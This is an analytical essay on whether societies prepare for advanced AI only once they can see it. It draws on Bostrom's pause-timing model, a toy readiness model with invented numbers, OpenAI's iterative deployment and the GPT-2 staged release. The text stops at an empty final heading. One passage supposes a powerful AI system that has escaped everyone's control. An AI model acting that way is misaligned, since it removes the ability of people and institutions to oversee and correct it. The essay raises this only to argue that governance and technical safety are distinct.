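# Does Society Prepare for Advanced AI Only Once It Can See It?

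## The claim that societies prepare only for AI they can see

Writers had spent years warning about where AI might lead before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot, to the public on 30 November 2022. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of machines far more capable than people. It helped make AI safety an academic field, according to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026). In July 2014 the philosopher Toby Ord considered in which decades people should work to avert such dangers in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an ancestor of ChatGPT, and released only a smaller model because it feared that people would generate deceptive or abusive text at scale, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*.

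Most of the official activity came after the release. The United States and the United Kingdom launched the first AI safety institutes, public bodies that study and test advanced models, in November 2023, according to *Policy and Governance* (2025), a chapter of Stanford HAI's annual AI Index. The chapter's online version counts one AI law from the American states in 2016, 49 by 2023 and 131 in 2024.

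Many people conclude from this sequence that governments, publics and institutions prepare for advanced AI only once they can see what it does, so years of waiting without visible systems add little readiness. ChatGPT's development gives this view some support. The program came from a model in the GPT-3.5 series, which finished training in early 2022, and OpenAI (2022) used nearly the same training methods as for an existing model, InstructGPT. Much of the underlying ability had therefore existed for months before the conversational format and free access made it visible to the public.

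### Two claims

The claim that societies prepare only for AI they can see combines a descriptive claim and a counterfactual one, which need separate evidence. The descriptive claim is that officials, money and legislative time turn to AI after outsiders can see what it does. Anyone can check this against dates. The counterfactual claim is that extra years without visible systems would have added little to societal readiness, meaning how well the public, the law, government bodies and other institutions can understand and handle advanced AI. This claim compares actual history with one in which, say, ChatGPT arrived five years later, which nobody can observe.

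Even as a description, the claim is false if "only" is taken literally. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT, and some governments had national AI strategies by 2019. A more defensible claim is that *most* of the effort came after ChatGPT, but the evidence for this depends on the measure. Across 75 countries, Stanford HAI found that mentions of AI in legislative proceedings rose 21 percent, from 1,557 in 2023 to 1,889 in 2024. Mentions had grown more than ninefold since 2016, an average of roughly 32 percent a year. Legislators were discussing AI more and more well before most of them had used a chatbot, and comparing the totals for 2016 and 2024 cannot show that the shift came in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. The AI safety institutes are better evidence, since no government had one before ChatGPT.

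Even if the descriptive claim is true, the counterfactual claim doesn't follow. Firefighters leave the station when an alarm rings, but the hydrants and years of drill still help them put out the fire. Similarly, about four months after ChatGPT's release, the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI took the service offline there for some weeks. The authority acted once the system was visible, which fits the descriptive claim. But it could act so fast because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation had given it the necessary powers in 2018, and the legislators who wrote that regulation did not have chatbots in mind.

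Ord's essay explains why some early work keeps its value in this way and some does not. He starts with a reason to wait, which he calls nearsightedness: the further off a danger lies, the less clearly anyone can see its shape, so early work often goes into the wrong problem. Four considerations pull the other way:

- Course setting: correcting a mistaken direction pays more the sooner it happens.
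- Self-improvement: a skill or a position of influence, once gained, serves for all the years that remain.
- Growth: people recruited early can recruit others.
- Serial depth: some work consists of stages that must follow one another, as the floors of a skyscraper do, and extra hands cannot compress it.

Ord guesses that specific research done too early could have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, while early work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. He was thinking about people who devote their careers to reducing existential risk (the risk of catastrophes that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects), not about ministries, but the pattern applies reasonably well to ministries too. A civil service that knows how to hire engineers would be useful whatever the AI of 2040 turned out to be, while a detailed statute written for that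 AI now would probably not fit it.

Time lags are another reason to prepare early. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper on a possible period in which AI speeds up research enormously, responds to the view that every problem except control of the AI itself should be left to later, more capable machines. It grants that this is sometimes right, since searching for drug candidates by hand today has limited value if AI will soon do it far faster. But treaties and new institutions can take years to negotiate, and terms of political office also last years. Precedents also become hard to change, as with the last major international agreement on outer space, which stood nearly unchanged for almost 60 years.

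A defender of the counterfactual claim can reasonably reply that it concerns *extra* years, and that early work can be indispensable while more of it adds nothing. If a few people could write the useful papers and train the useful officials in three years, then a fourth and a tenth year without visible systems would add little, even though the response would have failed without the first three. Ord partly concedes this point for serial depth, the consideration he trusts least, when he notes that the business examples he knows run to a couple of years at most. So the disagreement is about what limited early preparation. More time would have helped if the limit was the slow growth of a small field, but not if it was a lack of attention and money.

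### What societal readiness consists of

Readiness has four parts: public understanding, law, state capacity, and adaptation by firms and other institutions. All of them are easy to miscount.

Public understanding of AI improves when people's beliefs about it become more accurate, including their beliefs about where it fails and who controls it. In the introduction to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Yolanda Gil and Raymond Perrault note that both optimism and nervousness about AI rose worldwide in 2025, but neither trend shows whether people understood the technology better. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) reports wide gaps between experts and the public over what AI will do to employment, the economy and healthcare. A narrower gap would be weak evidence of learning, since the experts may be wrong. Repeated survey questions with checkable answers would give stronger evidence.

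Legal readiness for AI increases when a society adopts binding rules that fit the systems in question and that a court or an agency can enforce. Counting statutes does not measure this. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026) includes two state laws among the events of 2025. Montana's Right to Compute Act protects residents' right to own and use computing power for lawful AI activities. California's SB 53 requires developers of large models to disclose their safety protocols and report incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Both add to a count of AI laws, but only SB 53 gives officials a new way to learn what a developer is doing.

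State capacity is the staff, money, expertise and legal powers with which a government can carry out its decisions. The number of AI-related witnesses at US congressional hearings rose from 5 in 2017 to 102 in 2025. Over the same period, Stanford HAI reports, industry's share of the witnesses nearly tripled to 37 percent while academia's fell to 15 percent. If a legislature learns about products mainly from the companies that sell them, the total overstates how much capacity it has gained. Published strategies are also a poor guide to capacity. Stanford HAI treats its map of them as a record of intent, because it tracks what governments announced and not how well they carried it out. A government would show more capacity if one of its agencies could test a new model with its own experts and computers and had the legal power to act on the result.

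Adaptation covers everyone else, including schools, hospitals, banks, courts and employers. It means changing how they work, not just buying AI. A bank adapts when it stops accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity because software can now imitate voices, and a school adapts when it changes how it examines its pupils. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) tracks how organizations try to keep AI systems safe, fair and transparent. That is only part of adaptation, since the bank also has to deal with criminals who use AI. Some of the adjustment may reach well beyond single firms. OpenAI acknowledges in *AI progress and recommendations* that the economic transition may be very difficult and that the basic bargain between workers and society might have to change.

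The counterfactual claim could easily be true of one part of preparation and false of another. It's hard to see how the public could have learned much about how chatbots behave, such as their fluent mistakes, without using them. But a state can recruit technical staff at any time, if somebody is willing to pay for them before a crisis.

### How a capability becomes visible

Visible capability is the part of AI systems' abilities that people outside the developer can see. An ability may become visible through public use, a demonstration, a published test, a leak or an incident, and the way this happens affects who learns about it and how much they must take on trust.

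Public use requires the least trust, because anyone could ask ChatGPT a question about their own work and judge the answer. People also saw its weaknesses, including several that OpenAI had listed on the day of release, such as confident nonsense and answers that changed when the user rephrased the question. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* partly bases its case for gradual release on this kind of personal experience. In a demonstration, the developer picks the task. When DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, a very large audience saw a machine do one thing superbly but learned little about what else it could do. GPT-2 was a mixed case, because OpenAI warned about one model but released a weaker one, and outsiders could examine only the one it released.

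Published tests can be more informative than either, though few people read them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that in early 2023 the best models did little better than random guessing on science questions that require careful reasoning, and that by March 2025 the best models outscored experts with doctorates. Someone who used a chatbot mainly to tidy up emails could have missed this change.

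When a model leaks, its developer no longer controls when the public sees it. In early 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model (the numbers that make up a trained model) to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum. Incidents also take that control away from developers, but they reveal harm more directly than skill. Stanford HAI records that American lawmakers and regulators gave AI companions closer scrutiny in 2025, after a widely reported teenage suicide linked to conversations with one. The companion need not have been especially capable. People saw an effect on a vulnerable user, which no capability test would have measured.

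Visibility therefore depends on the audience, since a minister who receives a confidential briefing on an unreleased model can see its abilities while voters cannot. Private testing might be enough to start mobilization if only officials need to be informed, but if mobilization needs voters and newspapers, public use and incidents will matter far more than test scores. The ambiguity also makes the descriptive claim too easy to defend, because some demonstration or test precedes almost every law, and a defender can point to it afterwards. The claim is worth testing only if its defender says beforehand which kind of visibility should produce which kind of response.

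### Readiness and technical safety

Societal readiness is distinct from technical safety research, which tries to make AI systems behave as intended. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* lists societal resilience separately from safety and alignment (giving an AI system the aims its makers want) among the things that must keep pace with development. Either can fail while the other succeeds. A perfectly obedient AI would still help a would-be dictator, or a terrorist looking for a pathogen, if laws and institutions were weak. Even excellent laws would give little protection against a powerful system that had escaped everyone's control.

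Technical safety research and societal preparation are easy to confuse because both may speed up once a system exists. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes moderate progress in technical safety before the dangerous system is built and a burst afterwards, when researchers can study the real thing. But researchers need a system to experiment on, which they can do in secret, while societies need a reason to act. If a company built a dangerous system and kept it secret for a year, its safety team might make great progress while society became no better prepared. Evidence that safety research goes faster once the system exists is therefore not evidence that parliaments will act faster, or vice versa.

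### Why the claim matters for timing

Anyone who can influence when a dangerous technology arrives, whether by funding it, regulating it or agreeing to pause it, has to judge how much a delay would help. Formal treatments such as *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work) distinguish the risk a society runs each year without the technology from the one-off risk of introducing it. Waiting makes sense as long as each further year removes more one-off risk than it adds in yearly risk. How much a year removes depends partly on how well society prepares during it. If societies prepare only for AI they can see, preparation removes almost no risk during a year without visible systems.

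Someone who believes that societies prepare only for AI they can see will want the public to have early, weak systems soon, and will save any delay for the period when people can see what they are preparing for. Bostrom also worries that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped. Someone who rejects the claim will think that for each year earlier that developers release visible systems, there is one year less to negotiate treaties and train officials, which is slow work that cannot be hurried once people are alarmed.

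## How visible capability changes the value of a year of preparation

Bostrom's working paper on the timing of superintelligence relies partly on the idea that a year of preparation is worth more at some stages than at others. He divides the time before launch into two phases. Phase 1 runs from today until developers have an AGI they could deploy, and Phase 2 is any deliberate pause between then and large-scale deployment. His model covers only technical safety, but its structure also suits the question of when societies prepare.

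### Bostrom's two phases

During Phase 1, researchers can study weaker predecessors and work out general methods, but they don't know which algorithms the dangerous system will use. In Phase 2, they can examine the system itself, provoke its failures under controlled conditions and use its abilities in their research. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" at this point, but he expects it to run out because researchers will solve the easiest problems first. He therefore splits Phase 2 into four stretches and assumes, for each, the share of the remaining risk of catastrophe that a year of work removes.

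| Stretch | Length | Share of remaining risk removed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 0, 5, 10 or 20 years | 5% or 10% |
| Phase 2a | 0.3 years | 70% |
| Phase 2b | 1 year | 25% |
| Phase 2c | 5 years | 5% or 10% |
| Phase 2d | no end | 2% |

Phases 2a and 2b together remove about 48 percent of the risk in less than sixteen months. The same reduction would take more than twelve years at the 5 percent rate.

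How long to pause depends on what people lose by waiting. Bostrom counts only the interests of people who are alive now. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, or about 1,400 if superintelligence arrives and goes well, so with every year of delay some of them die before they can benefit. If Phase 1 lasts five years at the 5 percent rate, and launching AGI today would carry a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, the best pause lasts about nine months. At a 50 percent risk it lasts 1.3 years, and at 80 percent 2.2 years. Across his scenarios, the best pause very often lasts exactly 3.6 months or 1.3 years, which is when Phase 2a and Phase 2b end. Pausing is worthwhile while the windfall lasts, but usually stops being worthwhile soon afterwards.

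Bostrom then lets the decision-maker shorten Phase 1 as well. Suppose Phase 1 would normally take ten years at the 5 percent rate, and launching today would carry a 50 percent risk. The best plan, which follows a pattern he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to build AGI at once, pause for 1.3 years and launch 8.7 years ahead of schedule.

In this example, the risk at launch is about 26 percent on the fast plan, compared with about 16 percent if developers took the full ten years and then paused for the same 1.3 years. The fast plan still comes out ahead because ten years of ordinary deaths, together with a 3 percent yearly discount on the future, outweigh the ten extra percentage points of risk. At a starting risk of 95 percent they no longer do, and the best launch date moves to the end of the ten years. Readers who discussed the paper online objected that counting only living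 people nearly determines the answer. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse that stance all things considered, and that he had analyzed it as one component of a more complex view. Someone who gives weight to future generations could accept every rate in the table and still oppose launching early.

### When a society is doing the learning

Suppose that societal readiness follows the same curve, with slow progress while nobody can see the system, a burst once people can, and diminishing returns after that. Bostrom's plan would still need to change, because a different event starts the burst. Safety researchers make their fastest progress once they have the dangerous system itself, but legislators and teachers can start learning from something much weaker, as they did with ChatGPT. Society's burst can therefore fall inside Bostrom's Phase 1, years before anyone builds AGI, and hurrying through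 the rest of Phase 1 would take away years in which society could prepare with AI in view. On this assumption, the case for speed applies only until weak systems become visible.

The burst probably also lasts longer for a society. Engineers can run many experiments in 3.6 months. A legislature can hold hearings in that time, but it can rarely draft a statute, pass it and hire people to enforce it. A pause long enough to gain most of the technical windfall could therefore end before the legal response had properly begun.

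Even the technical windfall depends partly on institutions. In a further version of the model, Bostrom assumes that nobody knows the system's true risk, which could lie anywhere from 1 to 99 percent, and that researchers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. The system fails a test with a probability equal to its actual risk. Instead of fixing a date, the decision-maker launches early after passes and waits after failures. With the five-year Phase 1 at 5 percent, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2 to 17.3 percent. If AGI is available immediately, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and the risk rises slightly. Bostrom notes that the tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on them. A government without inspectors or legal powers would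 gain little from even a clear test result.

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers what extra years of visible AI might do for society. It compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2035 world, AI at today's level has had about a decade to spread through the economy. Governments, companies and individuals are used to it and are probably better at adopting later AI. They have also had more time for science and for thinking about strategy.

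Someone can believe that visible years improve readiness and still want only a limited number of them. Forethought estimates that, if humans keep control of AI, the future is worth more in the 2035 world than in either the 2027 world (by 30 to 50 percent) or the 2045 world (by 55 to 90 percent). The losses after 2035 come mainly from the growing influence of authoritarian governments. A longer wait also means more years in which, for example, someone could use early AI to engineer a pandemic. Forethought calls the note rough and has limited confidence in its conclusions, so the percentages are best read as considered guesses.

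Economists have modelled the narrower question of how fast regulators should let a technology spread while they are still learning about its harms. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns about the risks over time, and they find that adoption should start slowly and speed up later. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, shows that the case for delay depends on how that learning happens. If regulators learn from real-world use, faster adoption is generally better because harms surface sooner and regulators can respond earlier, and the argument is stronger if society can reverse the adoption. The two papers can therefore reach opposite conclusions about waiting even if they assume AI is equally dangerous.

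Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, put both kinds of learning into one model. Society learns by doing, as a firm scales the technology up, and by waiting, as time passes at a given scale. Learning by doing is dangerous because scaling up is irreversible, while learning by waiting delays the benefits. The firm may know more than the regulator and may care less about harm to others. The best policy in the model is for the regulator to cap how far the firm may scale up in each period and revise the cap as information arrives. If the firm goes slower than the cap, society does at least as well as it would have at the cap, so the regulator can guarantee a decent result without knowing the firm's private information.

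In the model, the two kinds of learning can also interact. For example, a side effect may appear only after enough people have used a product for long enough, so neither a long wait nor a quick scale-up alone would reveal it. Similarly, early work on readiness may be worth more in combination with later experience than it is alone.

### A small model of readiness

A few lines of arithmetic can show how much depends on each of these assumptions. The model here is only an illustration, with invented numbers that come from no data. Let U stand for unreadiness, which is 1 when a society has not prepared at all and 0 when it is fully prepared. Let V be 0 before people can see the systems and 1 afterwards. Then

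$$\frac{dU}{dt} = -(a + bV)\,U$$

Each year removes a share of the remaining unreadiness, just as each year in Bostrom's model removes a share of the remaining risk. The share depends only on *a* while the systems are invisible, and on *a* plus *b* once people can see them. If *a* is 0.02 a year and *b* is 0.18, a year without visible systems removes about 2 percent of the remaining unreadiness, and a year with them removes about 18 percent.

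A society that has four years without visible systems and then two with them ends at U = 0.62. Six more years before the systems become visible would lower U only to 0.55, while six more years afterwards would lower it to 0.19. This difference follows directly from making *b* nine times as large as *a*, so although it roughly fits the view that societies prepare only for AI they can see, it is not evidence for that view.

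The first change lets early work speed up the later response. Italy's data protection authority could act against ChatGPT within months because it already had the legal powers, and more such groundwork might have made the whole response faster. To reflect this, *b* now grows by a tenth of its original value for every year without visible systems, to 0.18 × (1 + 0.1 × those years). The society with four early years now ends with unreadiness of 0.54, and the society with ten ends with 0.38. The six extra early years remove about 0.15 of unreadiness, compared with 0.07 before.

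Visible years are still better, because adding the six years after the systems appear lowers U to 0.10. Groundwork helps by speeding up the later response, and two visible years are too few for it to have its full effect. If the total number of years is fixed, the best split in this version has ten more visible years than early ones. A society with twenty years should spend five without visible systems and fifteen with them, while a society with fewer than ten should have visible systems from the start. These splits assume that early releases do no harm and don't bring the dangerous system closer, which may well be false.

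One rough guide to the boost from early work is the past growth of the effective altruism community, a movement that has paid for much of the work on AI risk. Forethought estimates that growth at between 10 and 25 percent a year, which would make a community between 2.6 and 9.3 times as large over ten years. The invented rule only doubles *b* over the same period, but even that may not be cautious, because a government's response need not grow in proportion to the number of people offering advice. If officials were already ignoring the first hundred experts, another few hundred might make very little difference.

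The second change lets readiness fade. Trained staff leave, laws stop fitting the technology, and what a school learned about the chatbots of 2023 may not help it with later systems. Let readiness, R = 1 − U, decay at 0.1 a year while preparation adds to it:

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = (a + bV)(1 - R) - 0.1R$$

Readiness now has a ceiling, because at some level a year's preparation only replaces what the society loses in that year. The ceiling is near 0.17 without visible systems and 0.67 with them. A society that prepares for four years without visible systems and then two years with them reaches a readiness of 0.34. Six more years without visible systems would raise that to only 0.36, while six more with them would raise it to 0.61, close to the ceiling.

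| Unreadiness U at the end | 4 years without, 2 with | 10 years without, 2 with | 4 years without, 8 with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Early work speeds up the response | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| Readiness decays | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.39 |

In all three versions, the six extra years do from about three to more than nine times as much good when the systems are visible. Decay weakens the case for long preparation whether or not the systems are visible. If the ceiling is real, a society can raise its readiness above 0.67 only by preparing faster or forgetting more slowly, not by preparing for more years.

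### Partial visibility and the cost of a year

V can also fall between 0 and 1. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator first decide whether a developer may release an algorithm immediately or must test it in a sandbox, a restricted setting for experiments. The regulator then uses what it has learned to allow a public release or withdraw the algorithm. During the sandbox stage, officials can see the system but most of the public cannot. If each sandbox year counted as V = 0.5, six of them between the four early years and the two visible ones would put U at 0.32, between the basic model's 0.55 and 0.19. A value of 0.5 may be too high, since a sandbox can teach a regulator a good deal but gives voters no reason to demand a law.

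Visibility is also different from scale. When Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their model to include building institutions and other safeguards, they assume that harms stay as hard to deal with, or become harder, as the technology grows. In the readiness model, preparation speeds up once people can see the systems. Both can be true, and if they are, the most useful years are those when many people can see a system but it is not yet widely used for anything important. Once hospitals and banks depend on a system, everyone can see it, but regulators have less room to correct their mistakes.

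Whether a year of waiting is worthwhile also depends on the yearly background risk. Bostrom gives the exact rule from *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*: the best time to stop waiting is when the proportional rate at which safety improves has fallen to that risk. To illustrate with two more invented numbers, suppose the background risk is 1 percent a year and the chance that the new technology ends in catastrophe is 20 percent of U. At the start, a year without visible systems lowers that chance from 20 to 19.6 percent. This raises the chance of a good outcome by about half a percent, which is less than the background risk. A year with visible systems lowers the chance of catastrophe to 16.4 percent and raises the chance of a good outcome by 4.5 percent, and further visible years remain worthwhile until about the seventh. If the background risk were 0.3 percent, the first year would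 be worthwhile even without visible systems. Two people who agree on how societies prepare could therefore still disagree about waiting.

### What the evidence has to settle

The value of the years before advanced AI is visible depends on four quantities: the rate *a* at which societies prepare during those years, the extra rate *b* once they can see it, how much early work multiplies *b*, and the rate at which readiness decays. Each may differ across the parts of readiness. For example, *a* is probably close to zero for public understanding of chatbots, but not necessarily for state capacity.

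Estimating *a* requires judging how much of what people prepared before November 2022 proved useful afterwards. Counting strategies and papers would overstate *a* if many of them addressed the wrong problem, a danger Ord calls nearsightedness.

Estimating *b* is hard because legislators' interest in AI was already growing before ChatGPT, and ChatGPT reached most countries at about the same time, so there is no good group of similar countries without it to compare against.

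That common date makes the multiplier easier to estimate. Governments faced the same product at nearly the same moment after very different amounts of groundwork, so if the better-prepared ones responded faster or more competently, early work probably sped up the response. The comparison could overstate the effect, though, because a capable government is likely both to prepare early and to respond well, even if its preparation doesn't help its response.

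The decay rate will become clear only when attention moves elsewhere. It is low for an office that keeps its staff and budget after news coverage fades, and for a statute that still fits the systems on sale five years after it passes.

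## The case for releasing AI systems step by step

If societies prepare much faster for AI they can see, developers can help by letting them see it early. OpenAI calls this approach iterative deployment. It releases increasingly capable systems over time so that the company and society can learn from each one. OpenAI made the case for this approach in *Planning for AGI and beyond* in 2023, three months after it released ChatGPT, and restated it in *How we think about safety and alignment* in 2025.

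### OpenAI's argument

The argument starts from the difficulty of planning ahead. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that the right decisions about AI depend on the path the technology takes, and that most expert predictions had been wrong so far. This difficulty is close to the nearsightedness Ord describes, and corresponds to a low *a* in the readiness model.

OpenAI also claimed that a gradual transition to AGI is better than a sudden one because it gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening, experience the benefits and harms, adapt the economy and pass regulation. OpenAI expects them to do all this while real systems are available to them, so the claim relies on a high *b* as well as extra time.

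Another premise is that when AI systems are weak, a bad rule or a careless product does limited damage, and people can work out what they want from AI "while the stakes are relatively low". A society that had never dealt with weaker systems might have only one chance to handle a dangerous one correctly.

These premises support step-by-step release only if the lessons from one system still apply to the next. OpenAI defended this assumption in a 2025 post. It wrote that it had once expected AGI to arrive in a single discontinuous moment, but now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If progress is continuous, it argued, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. It also cautioned that insights from earlier models or different training methods are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

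The argument also assumes that governments and the public use the time they get. Neither post gives evidence for this, although it is the part of the argument that matters most for societal readiness. A company can learn from its users even if governments ignore its releases.

In 2023 OpenAI wrote that the balance of benefits and harms from releasing models might shift, for instance if releases helped malicious actors or accelerated an unsafe race, and that it would then change its plans. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked Nate Soares to comment on a draft. Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned of AI catastrophe, found this passage too vague to understand. The published version added only that OpenAI meant its plans "around continuous deployment". The 2025 post is more specific about the alternatives to a general release. OpenAI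 could offer a model only to trusted users, confine it to restricted settings, or release tools the AI had developed instead of the AI itself.

### The dispute over GPT-2

OpenAI had already tried releasing a model in steps in 2019. That February, its *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2, but the company publicly released only a version about 8 percent of the full size. It knew that other researchers could reproduce its work, but hoped that withholding the full model would limit how many did so at first and give the field more time to discuss the implications. In May it adopted what it called staged release, publishing a version about a quarter of the full size and giving the two largest versions to research partners. It released the full model in November. OpenAI's staff later disagreed about what the experiment had shown.

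The partners gave OpenAI findings it could use to decide on the next stage. In a Cornell study, people rated the credibility of text from the full GPT-2 model at 6.91 on a ten-point scale, and text from a version half its size at 6.72. OpenAI wrote that this small difference made it more inclined to release the full model. A center at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, but considered that rate too low to rely on the detector alone. OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

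During those months, according to a timeline OpenAI published in August 2019, the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built a similar model, kept its larger versions private and studied how to detect its output. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, decided against releasing a large GPT-2 model, and OpenAI testified in Congress about synthetic media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) described the main benefit of staged release as time between releases to analyze risks and benefits. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI thought both the staged release and the partnerships were worth repeating. But except for the testimony, this was mostly specialists learning from one another. OpenAI's control was also limited, because others had released larger language models before it published the full GPT-2.

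Many academic researchers thought at the time that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger of GPT-2, and some suspected a publicity stunt. In its 2025 post, OpenAI partly agreed with these critics, attributing the decision to its old belief in a sudden AGI, which had led it to treat existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research and a co-author of the 2019 announcement, publicly objected to this account. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, quotes him as saying that the GPT-2 release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it. He argued that OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, and that none of this depended on expecting a sudden leap.

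The texts from 2019 mostly support Brundage. In its February announcement, OpenAI justified withholding the model by the risk of deceptive and abusive text, not by any expectation of sudden AGI, and predicted that performance would keep improving with more computing power and data. In May, it described staged release as a way to give people time to assess each model and discuss its implications, which is very close to what it later said about ChatGPT. But in February it had promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months, so the staged plan came after the initial decision to withhold the model.

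Brundage was more concerned about the burden of proof. He thought the new account implied that anyone who wanted to hold back a model would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and that otherwise the company should "just keep shipping". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, made a related point in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. GPT-2 looks harmless in hindsight, but nobody knew that in February 2019, and a company can't recall a model once it has published the weights. Releasing smaller versions first let OpenAI check whether the fears were justified while it could still withhold the largest one.

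### Whether lessons carry over

If the next system differs greatly from the last, people may have learned the wrong things. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often, with minor changes each time, and he doubted that OpenAI's systems would differ so little. Mowshowitz counted several models since 2019 that plausibly opened up new kinds of use, including GPT-3 and GPT-4. He expected the most important jumps to come later, when existing safety methods might stop working just as the models became more dangerous.

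Soares had made a more radical version of this objection in his comments to Altman. He expected sharp changes that continuous deployment would not smooth out, and he didn't think releasing weak systems would prevent situations with only one chance to get things right. Altman wrote of avoiding such situations in his draft and of minimizing them in the published post. Soares also pointed out that a company can learn from its existing systems, without releasing new ones, by studying how they work internally.

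OpenAI partly agrees about the pace, writing in a 2023 post that even a transition that starts slowly will probably move quickly in its final stages. A defender of step-by-step release can still reply that technical staff and inspection powers would remain more useful after such a rapid change than knowledge of one chatbot's mistakes. The objection is therefore stronger against the claim that step-by-step release improves public understanding than against the claim that it builds state capacity.

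### Releasing and then waiting

Scott Alexander accepted the value of a gradual transition but argued that OpenAI was not providing one. In Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, he wrote that a company that took its own argument seriously would release one system, wait until society had fully adapted and safety researchers had learned all they could, and only then release the next. OpenAI had instead released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February 2023, and was preparing GPT-4. Alexander wrote that nobody thought society had even partially adapted to any of these.

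Alexander also guessed how OpenAI would reply. A careful company that pauses now will lose its lead to less careful rivals, so it should keep the lead and use it to pause later, when the systems are more dangerous and a year of study is more useful. Rapid research now also uses up the easy improvements, so later progress would depend on building larger computers, which takes time and is hard to hide. This is an argument about overhang, meaning computing power or know-how that builds up unused and could produce a sudden jump in capability when someone uses it.

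He doubted both arguments. OpenAI's own lead had lasted only a few months before Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models. The safety researchers he knew already had more than enough to study. The plan also works only if companies that race today become cautious later and governments respond sensibly to a crisis. His point about researchers applies at least as strongly to lawmakers, who had barely begun to consider the first chatbot when the next one appeared.

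Alexander also objected that chatbots "burn timeline", because even a harmless product attracts money and competitors, which brings the dangerous system closer. Mowshowitz thought that ChatGPT had mattered mainly because it set off a race to spend on AI. The readiness model can show how large this speed-up must be to outweigh the benefit of seeing AI sooner.

### When an earlier release raises readiness

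Suppose that, without a release, people would first see the systems in year $T_v$ and the dangerous system would arrive in year $T_d$. Preparation runs at rate *a* throughout and at the extra rate *b* after $T_v$, so the basic model gives unreadiness at arrival as

$$U = e^{-[aT_d + b(T_d - T_v)]}$$

Now suppose that a release brings visibility forward by *g* years and the dangerous system forward by *s* years. Society loses *s* years of preparation at rate *a*. The number of years with visible systems changes by *g* − *s*, because the period starts earlier but also ends earlier. The expression in square brackets therefore changes by *b*(*g* − *s*) − *as*, and readiness at arrival rises only if

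$$b(g - s) > as$$

The table uses the earlier illustrative values of 0.02 for *a* and 0.18 for *b*. It compares two possible releases with the case of no release, in which a society has four years without visible systems and then two with them.

| Release | *b*(*g* − *s*) | *as* | Years without, then with, visible systems | U at arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 4, then 2 | 0.62 |
| *g* = 2, *s* = 1 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 2, then 3 | 0.53 |
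| *g* = 1, *s* = 1.5 | −0.09 | 0.03 | 3, then 1.5 | 0.70 |

The society in the second row has one year less in total but is better prepared. In the third row, release adds a year of visibility at the start and removes a year and a half at the end, so society is worse off by both measures.

At these rates, *g* must exceed *s* by about 11 percent. If *a* were as high as *b*, *g* would have to be more than twice *s*. If *a* were zero, so that societies prepared only for AI they could see, the case for release would still fail whenever release brought the danger forward by as much as it brought visibility forward. Believing that early preparation is worthless therefore makes the case for release easier to make, but the case still depends on an estimate of *s*.

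Estimates of *s* are little better than guesses. Alexander noted that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had moved their expected date for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031 in about a year, which he thought was probably an overreaction. If a quarter of that change was real and caused by ChatGPT, *s* would be three years, and *g* would have to be at least 3.3 years. It's hard to believe that the world would have waited that long for another good chatbot when several companies had similar models. But if a rival had released one a year later, the rush of investment would probably have started then, so *s* would also be small. Competition limits both numbers, and for ChatGPT they may have been close enough that the sign of the result is uncertain.

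The condition is harder to meet for later releases. Once people can see AI systems, V is 1, and in the basic model another release adds no visibility, so any acceleration is a loss. To justify later releases, a defender of iterative deployment has to count visibility separately for each important ability. People who had used chatbots by 2023 had not yet seen AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, so releasing agents could still teach them something new.

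### Publishing what models can do

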